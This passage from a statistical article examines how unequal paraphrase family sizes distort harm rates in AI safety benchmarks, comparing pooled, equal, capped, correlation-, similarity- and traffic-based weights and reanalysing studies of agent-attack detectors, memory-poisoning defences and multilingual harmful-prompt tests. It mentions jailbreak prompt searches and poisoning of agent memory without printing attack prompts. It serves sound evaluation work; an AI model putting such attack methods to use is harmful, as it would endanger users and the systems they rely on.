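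Under balanced expansion, every $m_i-\bar m$ is zero, so the average does not shift. It also does not shift if family sizes differ but are uncorrelated with harm rates. For example, if one request has 500 variants and the rest have five each, the pooled rate still equals the request-weighted rate as long as the model's harm rate on the large family matches its average on the others.

Writing the covariance in terms of a correlation makes the formula easier to use:

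$$P-R=r\cdot\frac{s_m}{\bar m}\cdot s_h$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between family size and harm rate, $s_m/\bar m$ is the standard deviation of family sizes divided by their mean, and $s_h$ is the standard deviation of harm rates across families. If the standard deviation of sizes is half their mean, the standard deviation of harm rates is 30 points, and the correlation is 0.2, the shift is 0.2 × 0.5 × 30 = 3 points.

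Testers know the middle factor, the relative spread of family sizes, before they run any model, and it limits the shift. A correlation cannot exceed 1, and the standard deviation of numbers between 0 and 100 percent cannot exceed 50 points, so with a relative spread of 0.1 the two averages can differ by at most 5 points. With a relative spread of 1.5, the limit is 75 points, which is too high to rule out a large shift.

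Family size can also correlate with harm by chance. If sizes were assigned to requests at random among $K$ families, the correlation would typically be around $1/\sqrt{K-1}$ in either direction. That is 0.33 for ten families and 0.05 for 400, so the average of a set with few families can shift noticeably even when nothing about the requests influenced how many variants they got.

### What links family size to harm

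In many test sets, something about the requests does influence it. The clearest case is a search for prompts that work. Suppose testers try the same number of wordings for every request on one model and save only the successes. A family's size is then proportional to its harm rate, and the formula reduces to

$$P-R=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(h)}{R},$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(h)=s_h^2$. If half the requests have a harm rate of 10 percent and half have 50 percent, the request-weighted rate is 30 percent and the pooled rate is 43 percent.

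Those figures apply to a second model that has the same harm rate on each request but fails on different wordings. On the model the testers used to find the wordings, every saved wording has already worked, so both averages will be close to 100 percent however the families are weighted.

Saving every attempt up to the first success lowers the pooled rate instead. With the same two groups of requests, the easy ones take two attempts on average and the hard ones ten, so the pooled rate falls to about 17 percent. The request-weighted rate is also wrong, at about 47 percent instead of 30, because a family whose first attempt succeeds is recorded as 100 percent harmful. Equal weights correct for the number of variants in each family, but not for a stopping rule that depends on the results.

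When a generator refuses to paraphrase the most objectionable requests, those requests end up with small families. The model under test probably refuses them most often too, so the small families have low harm rates and the pooled rate is higher than the request-weighted one.

Barely harmful requests can instead produce larger families. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study, one of which asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly allowed. In the earlier study, 31 to 52 percent of the 160 prompts succeeded without any attack, depending on the model. An LLM is unlikely to refuse to paraphrase a question about dating apps, and the tested model is unlikely to refuse to answer it, so requests like this could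 become the largest families in an expanded set and have the highest harm rates.

People cause the same imbalance when they concentrate on known weak spots. A team that finds a model writing fake reviews may add 30 more prompts about them to its test set, which raises the model's pooled harm rate. If the developer then trains the model to refuse these requests, the pooled rate exaggerates the improvement. Suppose the fake-review family makes up 30 percent of the prompts but is only one of 100 base requests. If its harm rate drops from 80 percent to zero, the pooled rate falls by 24 percentage points and the request-weighted rate falls by 0.8.

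Chen and colleagues measured both parts of this process among players. Within a week, players reused 10.0 percent of the attacks that had broken their defence, but only 0.03 percent of comparable circulating attacks that had not reached them. Near-misses, where the reply began like a success but the game scored it as a failure, spread about as rarely as ordinary failures. Successful attacks gained the most copies because players copied what worked.

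Players who had suffered a breach also changed their defences. Attacks from the same family then became 24.5 percentage points less successful against them, relative to other defenders. The covariance between an attack's popularity and its success could therefore be positive early in such a log and smaller or negative later. The game rewarded successful attacks with virtual money from the victim's account, so the exact figures would not apply to a safety team. But a team that adds prompts after every failure has a similar reason to repeat what works.

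### A ranking that reverses

A large family can shift two models' averages by different amounts, which can change which model looks safer. Suppose a test set has 100 prompts made from ten base requests, one with 55 variants and the other nine with five each. Model A gives harmful answers to 22 of the 55 variants and to no other prompts. Model B gives a harmful answer to one variant in each small family and refuses everything in the large one.

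| | Harmful answers, large family | Harmful answers, small families | Pooled rate | Request-weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 22 of 55 | 0 of 45 | 22% | 4% |
| Model B | 0 of 55 | 9 of 45 | 9% | 18% |

Model A has a harm rate of 40 percent on one request and zero on the other nine, for a request-weighted rate of 4 percent. Model B has a harm rate of zero on one request and 20 percent on the other nine, for a request-weighted rate of 18 percent. B's request-weighted rate is more than four times A's, even though A's pooled rate is more than twice B's.

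The formula gives the same shifts. Family sizes have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 15, so their relative spread is 1.5. A's harm rates have a standard deviation of 12 points and a correlation of +1 with size, so its pooled rate is 1.5 × 12 = 18 points above its request-weighted rate. B's harm rates have a standard deviation of 6 points and a correlation of −1 with size, so its pooled rate is 9 points below its request-weighted rate.

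A family of 25 variants, rather than 55, is enough to reverse the ranking. Suppose each model's harm rate on each request stays the same and only the size of the large family changes. With 20 variants, A's pooled rate is 12.3 percent and B's is 13.8, so A still looks safer. With 25 variants, A's is 14.3 percent and B's is 12.9, so B looks safer even though neither model's behavior has changed.

For a comparison between models, the formula applies to the difference in their harm rates:

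$$(P_A-P_B)-(R_A-R_B)=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(m,\;h_A-h_B)}{\bar m}$$

The gap between two models' rates can be correct even when both rates are badly shifted, provided that the models differ no more on large families than on small ones. Models that share training data and weak spots are more likely to meet this condition than models from different developers.

Which of the two models is safer depends on what the rate is meant to estimate. If the 55 variants exist because a paraphrasing tool happened to work well on one request, the request-weighted rate is the better guide, and B is worse because at least one wording gets through for nine requests out of ten. If the prompts are a random sample of what users send, more than half of the harmful traffic concerns that one request, and A would do more than twice as much harm. A developer deciding what to fix would want the rate for each family.

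### Reanalyses of real results

Few papers report results both with and without family weights. *GRAD* (Song, Du and colleagues, 2026) does so for detectors, programs that read the record of an LLM agent's operations and predict whether the agent is under attack. The detectors learned from three datasets in turn. In sequential fine-tuning, a detector trains only on the current dataset, while in another method, Replay, it also trains on stored examples from earlier ones.

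Replay is more accurate than sequential fine-tuning, at 64.78 percent against 56.43, when every test sample within a dataset counts equally. If every family counts equally instead, Replay falls to 57.31 percent and sequential fine-tuning rises to 62.13. Both calculations give the three datasets equal weight, so the reversal comes entirely from the weights inside each dataset. Replay outperformed sequential fine-tuning mainly on samples from larger families.

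The paper's method trains a new detector component for each dataset and keeps the old ones. It beats Replay by 13.08 points when each sample counts equally and by 9.05 when each family counts equally. The results for the individual datasets fit the covariance formula well.

| Dataset | Test families per run | Mean family size | Gain over Replay, samples equal | Gain over Replay, families equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
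| Decomp | 56 | 1.07 | +18.33 | +18.38 |
| MCP | 25.8 | 2.15 | +3.82 | −6.72 |
| MRT | 5 | 11 | +17.09 | +15.49 |

Nearly every Decomp family has a single member, so reweighting barely changes the gain. MRT has by far the largest families, but its gain changes by less than two points. The gain on MCP changes by more than ten points, although its families average only about two samples. Mean family size is therefore a poor predictor of the shift, which depends on how unevenly the sizes are spread and whether the larger families favour one method. The negative MCP result is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from −17.01 to +1.38.

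Song and colleagues also tried leaving out the largest families. The gains on Decomp and MRT were still 18.66 and 14.86 points, but the gain on MCP fell to 2.56. This check is easy to run on any test set and shows whether a result comes from just one or two families.

A second stream of tests used attack families that were absent from training. The paper's method scored 51.11 percent and Replay 39.21 percent when each sample counted equally. When each family counted equally, the method fell to 47.5 percent and Replay rose to 53.5 percent, a lead of 6.0 points for Replay, with an interval of 2.2 to 9.7 points.

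That reversal calls for some caution. Random guessing would score 50 percent, so neither detector was much use on this stream under either weighting. The family calculation also left out up to one family per task that mixed attacks with harmless samples, so the weights may not account for all of the change.

Reweighting families can also change the balance between attacks and harmless items, which affects accuracy but not a harm rate measured only on harmful prompts. For example, suppose a test has one family of 20 harmless samples and ten families of two attacks each. A detector that labels everything an attack is right on 20 of the 40 samples, or 50 percent. If families count equally, its accuracy rises to 91 percent (ten of eleven families), but only because attacks now carry more weight.

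*Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of LLM security tools, addresses the same problem with source datasets, some of which contain only attacks and others only harmless prompts. It reports both a pooled score, which the larger datasets dominate, and an average that weights every dataset equally. It treats a large gap between the two as a sign of skew worth examining. It also compares each dataset's share of attacks in the training and test data. Whole datasets are much coarser groups than families of paraphrases, but reporting both scores would work just as well for families.

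In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) reanalyse a measure closer to a harm rate. They tested whether false or harmful content in an agent's long-term memory changes its later answers. Their corruption rate is the share of answers that match what the attacker wanted. The test set has 1,227 cases in 373 families, or about 3.3 per family. The main results compare 12 defences, and in an appendix they recalculate these results with every family counting equally. The table shows eight of the defences and the result for no defence.

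| Defence | Corruption rate, main results | Corruption rate, families equal | Rank among 12, main results | Rank among 12, families equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.55% | 65.34% | | |
| MIXed | 10.70% | 9.08% | 1 | 1 |
| LLMJudge Write | 17.84% | 14.48% | 2 | 2 |
| Write-time consistency check | 20.09% | 18.48% | 3 | 3 |
| Memory Sanitization | 27.27% | 26.19% | 4 | 7 |
| PromptGuard | 27.65% | 26.07% | 5 | 6 |
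| EraseAndCheck | 27.67% | 25.57% | 6 | 5 |
| SmoothLLM | 28.13% | 24.48% | 7 | 4 |
| Memory novelty anomaly filter | 43.39% | 49.17% | 10 | 10 |

The three best defences and the three weakest keep their places in the ranking. Memory Sanitization and SmoothLLM swap fourth and seventh place, but less than a point separated them to begin with, so neither ranking is a reliable basis for choosing between them.

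The direction of the shift varies with the defence. Without any defence, the corruption rate rises by 2.8 points when families count equally, so the larger families must have had lower corruption rates on average. With SmoothLLM it falls by 3.7 points, which suggests that the larger families had higher rates. One correction factor for the whole benchmark would therefore be wrong for most rows. Family size may not explain the whole change, because the second calculation also averages over models, memory formats and test questions in its own order before averaging over families.

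The shifts are modest partly because Gao and colleagues capped the number of cases per family when they chose the final set, to keep a few templates from dominating. The cap limits the relative spread of sizes in the formula, so the shifts could be larger in a benchmark without one.

The family weights also don't correct for some scenarios having more families than others. The benchmark began with 100 scenarios, each with three difficulty levels and three channels into memory, which made 900 possible families. One scenario can therefore supply up to nine of the 373 surviving families, and a scenario that supplies nine gets nine times the weight of a scenario that supplies one.

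Filtering also shifted the balance between difficulty levels. The hardest level to defend against made up 35 percent of the 12,760 drafts but 51 percent of the final cases. Without a defence, its corruption rate was 76.72 percent, compared with 45.37 and 51.73 percent for the other two levels. If the levels had kept their original shares, the three rates would have averaged 58.6 percent instead of 62.6, a bigger change than reweighting families produced. This assumes that the discarded cases would have behaved like those that stayed, which is doubtful because reviewers removed some for failing to produce the intended effect.

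Rankings of general ability can move further. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024) regrouped the prompts of several benchmarks by which models succeeded on them, regardless of wording, and found that models moved by as many as five places. This method puts prompts with similar success rates together, which makes the groups as different from each other as possible and raises $s_h$ in the formula. Families of paraphrases usually contain a mixture of refusals and harmful answers, so a safety tester should probably expect smaller changes in rank.

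Readers can rarely check this themselves, because the calculation needs the size and harm rate of every family and most papers publish only totals. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define attack success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code. Existing logs were also not detailed enough for the reanalysis they wanted, so they ran new experiments. If a paper lists its family sizes, readers can at least work out the largest possible shift. If it also lists each family's harm rate, they can calculate either average or apply another weighting.

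## Weighting schemes that correct for family size

A weighting scheme gives each family a weight $W_i$ and takes the weighted mean of the families' harm rates:

$$\hat\alpha=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} W_i\,h_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} W_i}$$

Unless the tester decides otherwise, the $m_i$ variants in family $i$ share its weight $W_i$ equally, so each has weight $W_i/m_i$. Setting $W_i=m_i$ gives the pooled rate, and setting every $W_i$ to 1 gives the request-weighted rate. Several alternatives are compromises in which a family's weight grows with its size, but more slowly than in pooling.

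In the ten-request example, the choice of weights determines which model looks safer. Model A's harm rate is 40 percent on the family of 55 variants and zero on the nine families of five, while model B's is zero on the large family and 20 percent on the small ones. If the large family gets a share $s$ of the total weight, A's average is $40s$ percent and B's is $20(1-s)$ percent. A looks safer when $s$ is below one third, and B looks safer when it is above. In the table, ρ is the intra-family correlation, which measures how alike the outcomes within a family are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

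| Weighting | Large family's share | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 55% | 22% | 9% |
| Equal weights, or one variant drawn per family | 10% | 4% | 18% |
| Cap of 10 variants per family | 18.2% | 7.3% | 16.4% |
| Correlation-based, ρ = 0.1 | 21.1% | 8.4% | 15.8% |
| Correlation-based, ρ = 0.5 | 11.6% | 4.6% | 17.7% |
| Similarity-based, large family split into five groups | 35.7% | 14.3% | 12.9% |
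| Traffic-based, large family 30% of real requests | 30% | 12% | 14% |

### Equal weights and repeated drawing

To make every family count equally, a tester gives each variant the weight

$$\frac{1}{K\,m_i}.$$

In the example, a variant in the large family gets a weight of 1/550 and a variant in a small family gets 1/50, which is eleven times as much. This weighting suits a tester who wants to know how often a model helps with a request picked at random from the list, in a wording picked at random from its family.

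Biostatisticians have studied the same choice for more than twenty years. They call cluster size *informative* when it is related to the outcome. Seaman, Pavlou and Copas (2014), in *Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size*, give the example of an experiment that exposes pregnant animals to a toxin. Mothers sensitive to the toxin may lose more foetuses and so have smaller litters, and more of their surviving pups may have birth defects. An average over pups then gives the sensitive mothers less weight than an average over litters does.

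Hoffman, Sen and Weinberg proposed a solution in 2001 called *within-cluster resampling*. The analyst draws one member at random from each cluster, analyses the draws as independent data, repeats this many times and averages the results. For a harm rate, let $y_{ij}$ be 1 if variant $j$ of family $i$ drew a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and let $J_i$ be the variant drawn. The expected result of one round is

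$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} y_{iJ_i}\right]=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{m_i}\frac{1}{m_i}\,y_{ij}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} h_i,$$

which is the request-weighted rate.

A single round keeps one random prompt per family, so its results are noisy. In the example, model A scores either 0 or 10 percent, and model B's score has a standard deviation of 12 points around its mean of 18. A appears safer in about 75 percent of rounds, the models tie in about 20 percent, and B appears safer in about 5 percent. Averaging over 1,000 rounds reduces the standard deviation of B's score to about 0.4 points.

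Williamson, Datta and Satten reached the same target in 2003 without any drawing, by putting the weights into the equation that defines the estimate. For a plain average $\mu$, their equation reduces to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{j=1}^{m_i}(y_{ij}-\mu)=0.$$

The inner sum equals $m_i(h_i-\mu)$, so the factor $1/m_i$ cancels the family size and leaves $\sum_i(h_i-\mu)=0$, whose solution is the mean of the families' rates. Without this factor, larger families get more weight and the solution is the pooled rate.

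As Seaman and colleagues explain, the two methods give the same answer in large samples, and the equation takes less computing. Neither is necessary for a plain harm rate, because you can average the family rates directly. The equation is more useful when the harm rate $\mu$ may depend on other variables. *On the Interplay Between Exposure Misclassification and Informative Cluster Size* (2019) sets out this general version. A safety tester could use it to estimate how the harm rate varies with prompt length or language while counting every family once. Resampling is useful with software that accepts only independent data.

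Giving families equal weight is hard to defend when some are very small. A family with one variant can only have a harm rate of 0 or 100 percent, yet it counts as much toward the average as a family with 55.

Equal weights also can't correct for variants that are systematically missing. Seaman, Pavlou and Copas (2014), in *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative*, distinguish the observed members of a cluster from the complete cluster. Equal weights describe the complete clusters if every cluster keeps at least one member and the missing members are a random selection within their cluster. An LLM that refuses to write the bluntest paraphrases breaks the second condition. If it refuses to write any paraphrase of a request, and the original wording is missing too, that request drops out of the average.

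### Capping large families

A cap limits how much weight a family can have:

$$W_i=\min(m_i,\,c)$$

Testers can apply a cap of $c$ by deleting surplus variants at random, or by reducing the weights of all the variants, which discards no data. With a cap of 10, deleting 45 of the 55 variants in the example would add random error with a standard deviation of about 2.6 points to model A's average.

Testers can apply a cap before they run any model, which saves money when responses are expensive to collect. Gao and colleagues limited family sizes in MemPoison in this way. But the result estimates the harm rate for a list in which no request appears more than $c$ times, which few people would want to know for its own sake. Families below the cap also stay unequal, so a family of ten still counts ten times as much as a family of one.

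The choice of $c$ can decide a ranking. In the example, a cap of 5 gives all ten families equal weight. A looks safer under any cap up to 22, and B looks safer under any cap of 23 or more. Testers who use a cap should therefore set it before they see the results.

### Weights based on correlation

Correlation-based weights count each family according to the amount of independent information in it. Suppose every verdict has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two verdicts in the same family have correlation ρ. The variance of a family's harm rate is then

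$$\mathrm{Var}(h_i)=\frac{\sigma^2}{m_i}\bigl[1+(m_i-1)\rho\bigr].$$

If ρ is 0, the variance falls in proportion to the number of variants. If ρ is 1, every variant gives the same outcome, so the variance stays at $\sigma^2$ however many there are. A weighted mean of independent quantities with the same expected value is most precise when each quantity's weight is proportional to one over its variance. Dropping the constant $\sigma^2$ gives

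$$W_i=\frac{m_i}{1+(m_i-1)\rho}.$$

This weight equals $m_i$ when ρ is 0 and 1 when ρ is 1, so the scheme ranges from pooling all prompts to weighting every family equally. At ρ = 0.5, the family of 55 has a weight of 55/28, or 1.96, and a family of five has a weight of 5/3, or 1.67. No family's weight can exceed 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.5 even a family with thousands of variants counts less than twice as much as a prompt with no paraphrases.

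These weights suit a tester who has good reason to think that family size is unrelated to harm and wants the most precise estimate. If size and harm are related, the families don't share one expected rate, and the weights determine which average the tester estimates. Seaman and colleagues show that when cluster size is related to the outcome, a method with correlation-based weights converges to a value that depends on the assumed correlation. This value is generally neither the average over members nor the average over clusters, so they advise against using these methods in such cases.

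The example has this problem. A's average falls from 22 percent at ρ = 0 to 8.4 percent at ρ = 0.1 and 4.6 percent at ρ = 0.5, and the two models swap ranks at a ρ of about 0.03. Two testers who collected identical responses but estimated ρ slightly differently could disagree about which model is safer, and collecting more prompts of the same kind would not resolve the disagreement.

### Hierarchical models

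A *hierarchical model* treats the families' true harm rates as draws from a common distribution and estimates them together. It moves each observed rate towards the overall mean $\mu$, and it moves the rates of small families furthest because they contain the least evidence. In the simplest version, the adjusted rate is

$$\tilde h_i=B_i\,h_i+(1-B_i)\,\mu,\qquad B_i=\frac{m_i\,\rho}{1+(m_i-1)\rho}.$$

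At ρ = 0.5, the adjusted rate for a family of 55 variants keeps 98 percent of the raw rate's distance from the overall mean. A family of five keeps 83 percent, and a family of one keeps half. If the overall mean is 18 percent and a family's only variant drew a harmful answer, the adjusted rate for that request is 59 percent instead of 100 percent.

The adjusted rates help a developer decide which requests to work on first. A ranking by raw harm rate tends to put one-variant families at the top and bottom because their rates can only be 0% or 100%.

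Hierarchical models are less useful for estimating the overall rate. The factor $B_i$ is the correlation-based weight multiplied by ρ. If the model uses those weights to estimate $\mu$, the upward and downward adjustments cancel, and the mean of the adjusted rates is $\mu$. In the example, that gives 4.6 percent for model A and 17.7 percent for model B at ρ = 0.5, the same rates that the correlation-based weights give. Models for yes-or-no verdicts usually work with log-odds instead of percentages, which changes the numbers somewhat, but they too usually assume that family size is unrelated to harm.

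*What is estimated in cluster randomized crossover trials with informative sizes?* (Lee, Forbes and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when that assumption fails. In these trials, whole clusters such as hospitals receive one treatment and later switch to the other. Sizes are informative, in the paper's sense, when the treatment effect varies with cluster size. The equivalent in safety testing is a gap between two AI models that differs between large and small families.

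In earlier work on simpler trials, mixed-effects models (a common type of hierarchical model) converged to neither the average over individuals nor the average over clusters, even when weighted by inverse cluster size. In the crossover trials, one type of mixed-effects model did not match any meaningful average, but a simpler type did under some conditions. The plain estimating equations matched the average over individuals without weights and the average over clusters with weights.

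One remedy is to include family size as a variable in the model, estimate a harm rate for each size, and average these rates with every family counting once. According to Seaman and colleagues, including size makes it uninformative by construction but also changes the meaning of the other estimates, which then compare only families of equal size. The averaging step is therefore essential, but it works only if the model correctly describes how harm varies with size, and ten families are too few to check that.

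### Weights based on similarity

Similarity weights avoid sorting prompts into families at all. The tester counts how many prompts in the set are close to prompt $j$, including $j$ itself, and gives the prompt a weight of one over that number:

$$w_j=\frac{1}{n_j},\qquad n_j=\#\{k:\ \mathrm{sim}(j,k)\ge t\}$$

Here $t$ is a similarity threshold. Biologists use the same formula for protein sequences, because databases hold many near-copies of the most studied proteins.

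If every variant in a family is close to all the others and to nothing else, $n_j$ equals the family size, and the result is the same as with equal family weights. The two methods differ when the boundaries between families are unclear. In the chain of three prompts that ask for a phishing email, an email with a fake login page, and only the login page, the middle prompt has three neighbours and the others have two each, counting each prompt as its own neighbour. Their weights are therefore 1/3, 1/2 and 1/2, for a total of 1.33. This is more sensible than the total from a strict grouping, which would be 1 if the prompts were treated as one family and 3 if they were treated as separate requests.

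The resulting average reflects distinct wordings, as separated by the threshold, more than distinct requests. A family with varied wordings keeps more weight than a family of near-copies. Suppose the threshold splits the 55 variants in the example into five groups of 11, with the harmful answers spread evenly over them. The large family then has a weight of 5 against 9 for the small families combined, and B looks slightly safer than A. A request translated into 60 languages could also count 60 times if the similarity measure does not work across languages.

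Similarity weighting also gives odd prompts too much influence. A garbled paraphrase with no close neighbours gets a weight of 1, the same as the combined weight of a family of 55 near-copies. Similarity weights are best kept for merged datasets that don't record which prompts were derived from which, and used only after someone has checked the most heavily weighted prompts by hand.

### Weights from outside the test set

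All the weights so far come from the test set. Estimating how often a model causes harm in use requires outside data on how often people make each request. If request $i$ accounts for a share $w_i$ of harmful traffic, then $W_i=w_i$, and each of its $m_i$ variants gets weight $w_i/m_i$.

For trials that measure only some members of each cluster, *Inference for Cluster Randomized Experiments with Non-ignorable Cluster Sizes* (2022) weights each measured member by the cluster's true size divided by the number of members measured. In a safety test, if a month of logs contains 600 phishing requests and the test set has 20 phishing variants, each variant represents 30 real requests.

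In the ten-request example, suppose logs show that the large family's request makes up 30 percent of harmful traffic and the other nine requests share the rest equally. Model A's estimate is then 12 percent and model B's is 14 percent. B is the worse model unless that request makes up more than a third of the traffic, no matter how many variants are in the test set. A tester without exact logs may still be able to tell whether the true share is above or below one third.

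Traffic shares are difficult to measure. Thomas, Denault and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Probability Weighting in a Post-Bayesian World*, deal with a similar problem in which researchers have a large but unrepresentative dataset and a small representative one. They train a classifier to tell the two apart and use it to estimate a weight for each data point, equal to how common that kind of point is in the target population relative to the large dataset. They then hold the weights fixed during the main analysis.

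A safety team could do the same with its test prompts and a sample of real ones. It would have to check what the classifier had learned, since machine-made paraphrases may differ from real prompts more in punctuation or length than in what they ask for.

Weighting cannot correct for requests that are missing from the test set. In Thomas and colleagues' terms, the source data must cover everything that occurs in the target population. If a fifth of harmful traffic involves requests that the test set omits, the weighted rate describes at most the other four fifths.

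Very unequal weights also waste data. Thomas and colleagues measure this with a formula from the statistician Leslie Kish:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

With the 30 percent share above, the ten families give about as much precision as 6.9 equally weighted ones. If one request made up 90 percent of the traffic, the ten families would give only as much precision as 1.2 equally weighted ones, because the result would depend almost entirely on that request.

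Weighting by traffic treats one request for a rude limerick the same as one request for a mass poisoning plan. Testers can instead weight by severity, or by traffic multiplied by severity, to estimate expected damage. If the large family's request is five times as serious as each of the other nine, weighting by severity gives A a score of 5 × 40 / 14, or 14.3, and B a score of 9 × 20 / 14, or 12.9. These scores are no longer shares of anything a reader could count, and they depend on severity ratings over which reasonable people differ. It is better to publish the ratings alongside the family rates, so that readers can substitute their own.

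### The price of equal weights

Equal weights remove the influence of family size, usually at some cost in precision. Seaman and colleagues give a formula for the case in which outcomes within a cluster are unrelated. Relative to pooling, the efficiency of equal weights is

$$\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}(m)\,\mathbb{E}(1/m)}.$$

If half the families have one variant and half have four, the efficiency is 1 / (2.5 × 0.625) = 0.64, so a tester would need about 56 percent more data to match the precision of the pooled rate. In the ten-request example, the efficiency is 0.55.

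The precision lost by equal weighting depends heavily on ρ. With the same sizes of one and four but a ρ of 0.5, the variance of the equally weighted average is about 8 percent lower than that of the pooled rate, and only about 6 percent above the lowest possible with any weights. Pooling is less precise here because it gives the family of four 80 percent of the weight in each pair, although its four related verdicts carry only as much information as 1.6 independent ones. In the ten-request example, equal weights become more precise than pooling once ρ exceeds about 0.035. A single very large family adds noise to the pooled rate by making it depend mostly on one request.

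Simulations also suggest that weighting by inverse cluster size often does little harm when it is not needed. *Adjusting for informative cluster size in pseudo-value based regression approaches* (2022) compared analyses with and without these weights on data in which cluster size was unrelated to the outcome. The estimates were nearly identical, and the tests had similar power to detect an effect. These were simulations of medical follow-up data, so the exact results do not carry over to safety tests.

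Precision-based weights can bias the estimate, which is harder to see than the extra noise from equal weights. If family size and harm are related, correlation-based weights with ρ = 0.1 put model A at 8.4 percent when its request-weighted rate is 4 percent. Testing more requests with the same pattern of sizes would make the estimate more precise but would not move it towards 4 percent. The extra noise from equal weights shrinks as the number of families grows, so equal weights are the safer default for a set with hundreds of families if the tester wants a rate over requests. Precision-based weights make more sense for a set with a few dozen families whose sizes came from something unrelated to harm, such as a random number generator.

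*Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* takes a similar position on medical data, allowing mixed-effects models when there is a strong reason in advance to believe size is uninformative. A formal test can also check whether the weighted and unweighted estimates differ by more than chance would explain. But with few families the test will often miss a real difference, so a negative result does not justify pooling.

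Unlike researchers who study litters, safety testers can write more variants when a family has only one. Bringing the smallest families up to five variants would often improve an equally weighted average more than any refinement of the weights, and it takes little work compared with writing new requests.

### Weights within a family

Family weights do not change the balance of wordings inside a family, where each added paraphrase makes the original wording count for less.

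To prevent this, the tester can first divide the family's weight equally between types of variant, and then divide each type's share among its members. If family $i$ has $T$ types and $n_{it}$ variants of type $t$, each of those variants gets

$$v_{it}=\frac{1}{T\,n_{it}}.$$

*Pseudo-value regression of clustered multistate current status data with informative cluster sizes* (2022) uses this formula with two groups per cluster. If a model refuses the original wording and gives harmful answers to three of nine paraphrases, the plain mean harmful-answer rate over the ten variants is 30 percent. Giving the original and the group of paraphrases equal weight makes the rate half of zero plus half of 33.3 percent, or 16.7 percent. The second figure represents the original wording more fairly, but it is noisier because it depends heavily on a single response.

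The formula requires every family to contain every type. When some types are missing, one proposed extension replaces the actual number of variants of a type with the number a model predicts. Seaman and colleagues show that this extension describes hypothetical larger clusters with no missing types, and that its result depends on which variables the model uses. MSafeTemp has no culturally localised English prompts, because it localises prompts only for the other languages. A weight for localised English prompts would be meaningless, so it is better to report a separate rate for each type.

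An October 2026 study by Neuwinger and colleagues provides the best recent evidence on how much the type of variant matters. Besides the HarmBench behaviours, it used 500 held-out prompts from WildGuardMix, another collection of harmful prompts. The pipeline expanded the WildGuardMix prompts into 44 languages, using the same five fillings and three templates as before (one main template and two paraphrases of it). Seven open models answered 307,565 of these harmful variants, always choosing the most likely next token, and another model, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, judged the responses. The table compares harm rates on the main templates and the paraphrases, and includes results for HarmBench in 60 languages.

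| Model | WildGuard, main | WildGuard, paraphrases | HarmBench, main | HarmBench, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 9.3% | 11.2% | 13.9% | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.1% | 6.1% | 5.4% | 5.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.5% | 3.6% | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| Apertus-8B | 9.3% | 10.9% | 11.3% | 9.4% |
| Apertus-70B | 11.7% | 15.4% | 15.0% | 11.8% |

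On the WildGuard prompts, every model had a higher rate of harmful responses to paraphrases than to the originals, and Olmo's rate was higher in 43 of the 44 languages. All 44 languages share the same 500 requests, so this is weaker evidence than 44 independent comparisons would give. On HarmBench, the difference disappears or reverses. Neuwinger and colleagues suggest that this is because a paraphrase mostly restates a HarmBench behaviour, which is one direct sentence, but can change the framing of a long WildGuard prompt. No fixed correction for paraphrases would fit both sets. Apertus-70B would need an adjustment of 3.7 points in one direction on WildGuard and about 3 points in the other on HarmBench.

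The study also compared the two kinds of template within each *cell*, meaning one request in one language. For Olmo on HarmBench, the paraphrases had the higher harm rate in 3,351 cells and the main template in 2,795, even though the paraphrases' pooled rate was 0.6 points lower. Neuwinger and colleagues explain that a few cells with very high harm rates dominate the pooled rate, while the count gives every cell equal weight.

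A full cell has ten paraphrased prompts and only five from the main template, so an even split is the wrong benchmark when counting the cells in which each group has the higher rate of harmful answers. If all 15 prompts are equally risky and exactly one draws a harmful answer, the paraphrases have the higher rate two times out of three. If exactly two do, the main template has the higher rate about 57 percent of the time. On WildGuard, the paraphrases had the higher rate in 4,554 of Olmo's cells and the main template in 2,603. The paraphrases' share, 64 percent, is close to what isolated failures alone would produce. The difference in average rates is better evidence than the number of cells.

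Changing the weight of paraphrases relative to main templates barely affects Olmo's overall WildGuard rate, which is about 10.6 percent if every variant counts equally and 10.3 percent if the two groups get equal total weight. The weight given to the original English prompts matters far more, because Olmo gave harmful answers to only 2.8 percent of them and the test set contains roughly 600 variants of each. Giving the original half of each family's weight would lower Olmo's rate to 6.7 percent.

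The weight given to each language can change which model ranks as safer. On WildGuard, Olmo's harm rate was 4.1 percent on the English templates and averaged 10.7 percent over the other 43 languages. Llama's was 11.9 percent in English and 5.6 percent elsewhere. If all languages count equally, Llama looks much safer, at 5.7 percent against 10.6. If half of a service's harmful requests are in English and the rest are spread evenly over the other languages, Olmo looks safer, at 7.4 percent against 8.8. The ranking changes when about 40 percent of harmful requests are in English. Every request in this test set has nearly the same number of variants, so equal family weights would not reveal the problem.

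Types with similar average rates can still expose failures on different requests. When Neuwinger and colleagues held the wording fixed, localised and generic fillings drew harmful answers about equally often, but fewer than half of the behaviours exposed by either kind were exposed by both. Dropping one type would leave the average almost unchanged but hide many of the failures, which is a good reason to publish rates by type and by family as well as the weighted total.

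### How benchmarks weight their results

A widely known benchmark uses pooling. *AILuminate* (2025) describes version 1.0 of a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. Its score is the number of unsafe responses divided by the number of all responses:

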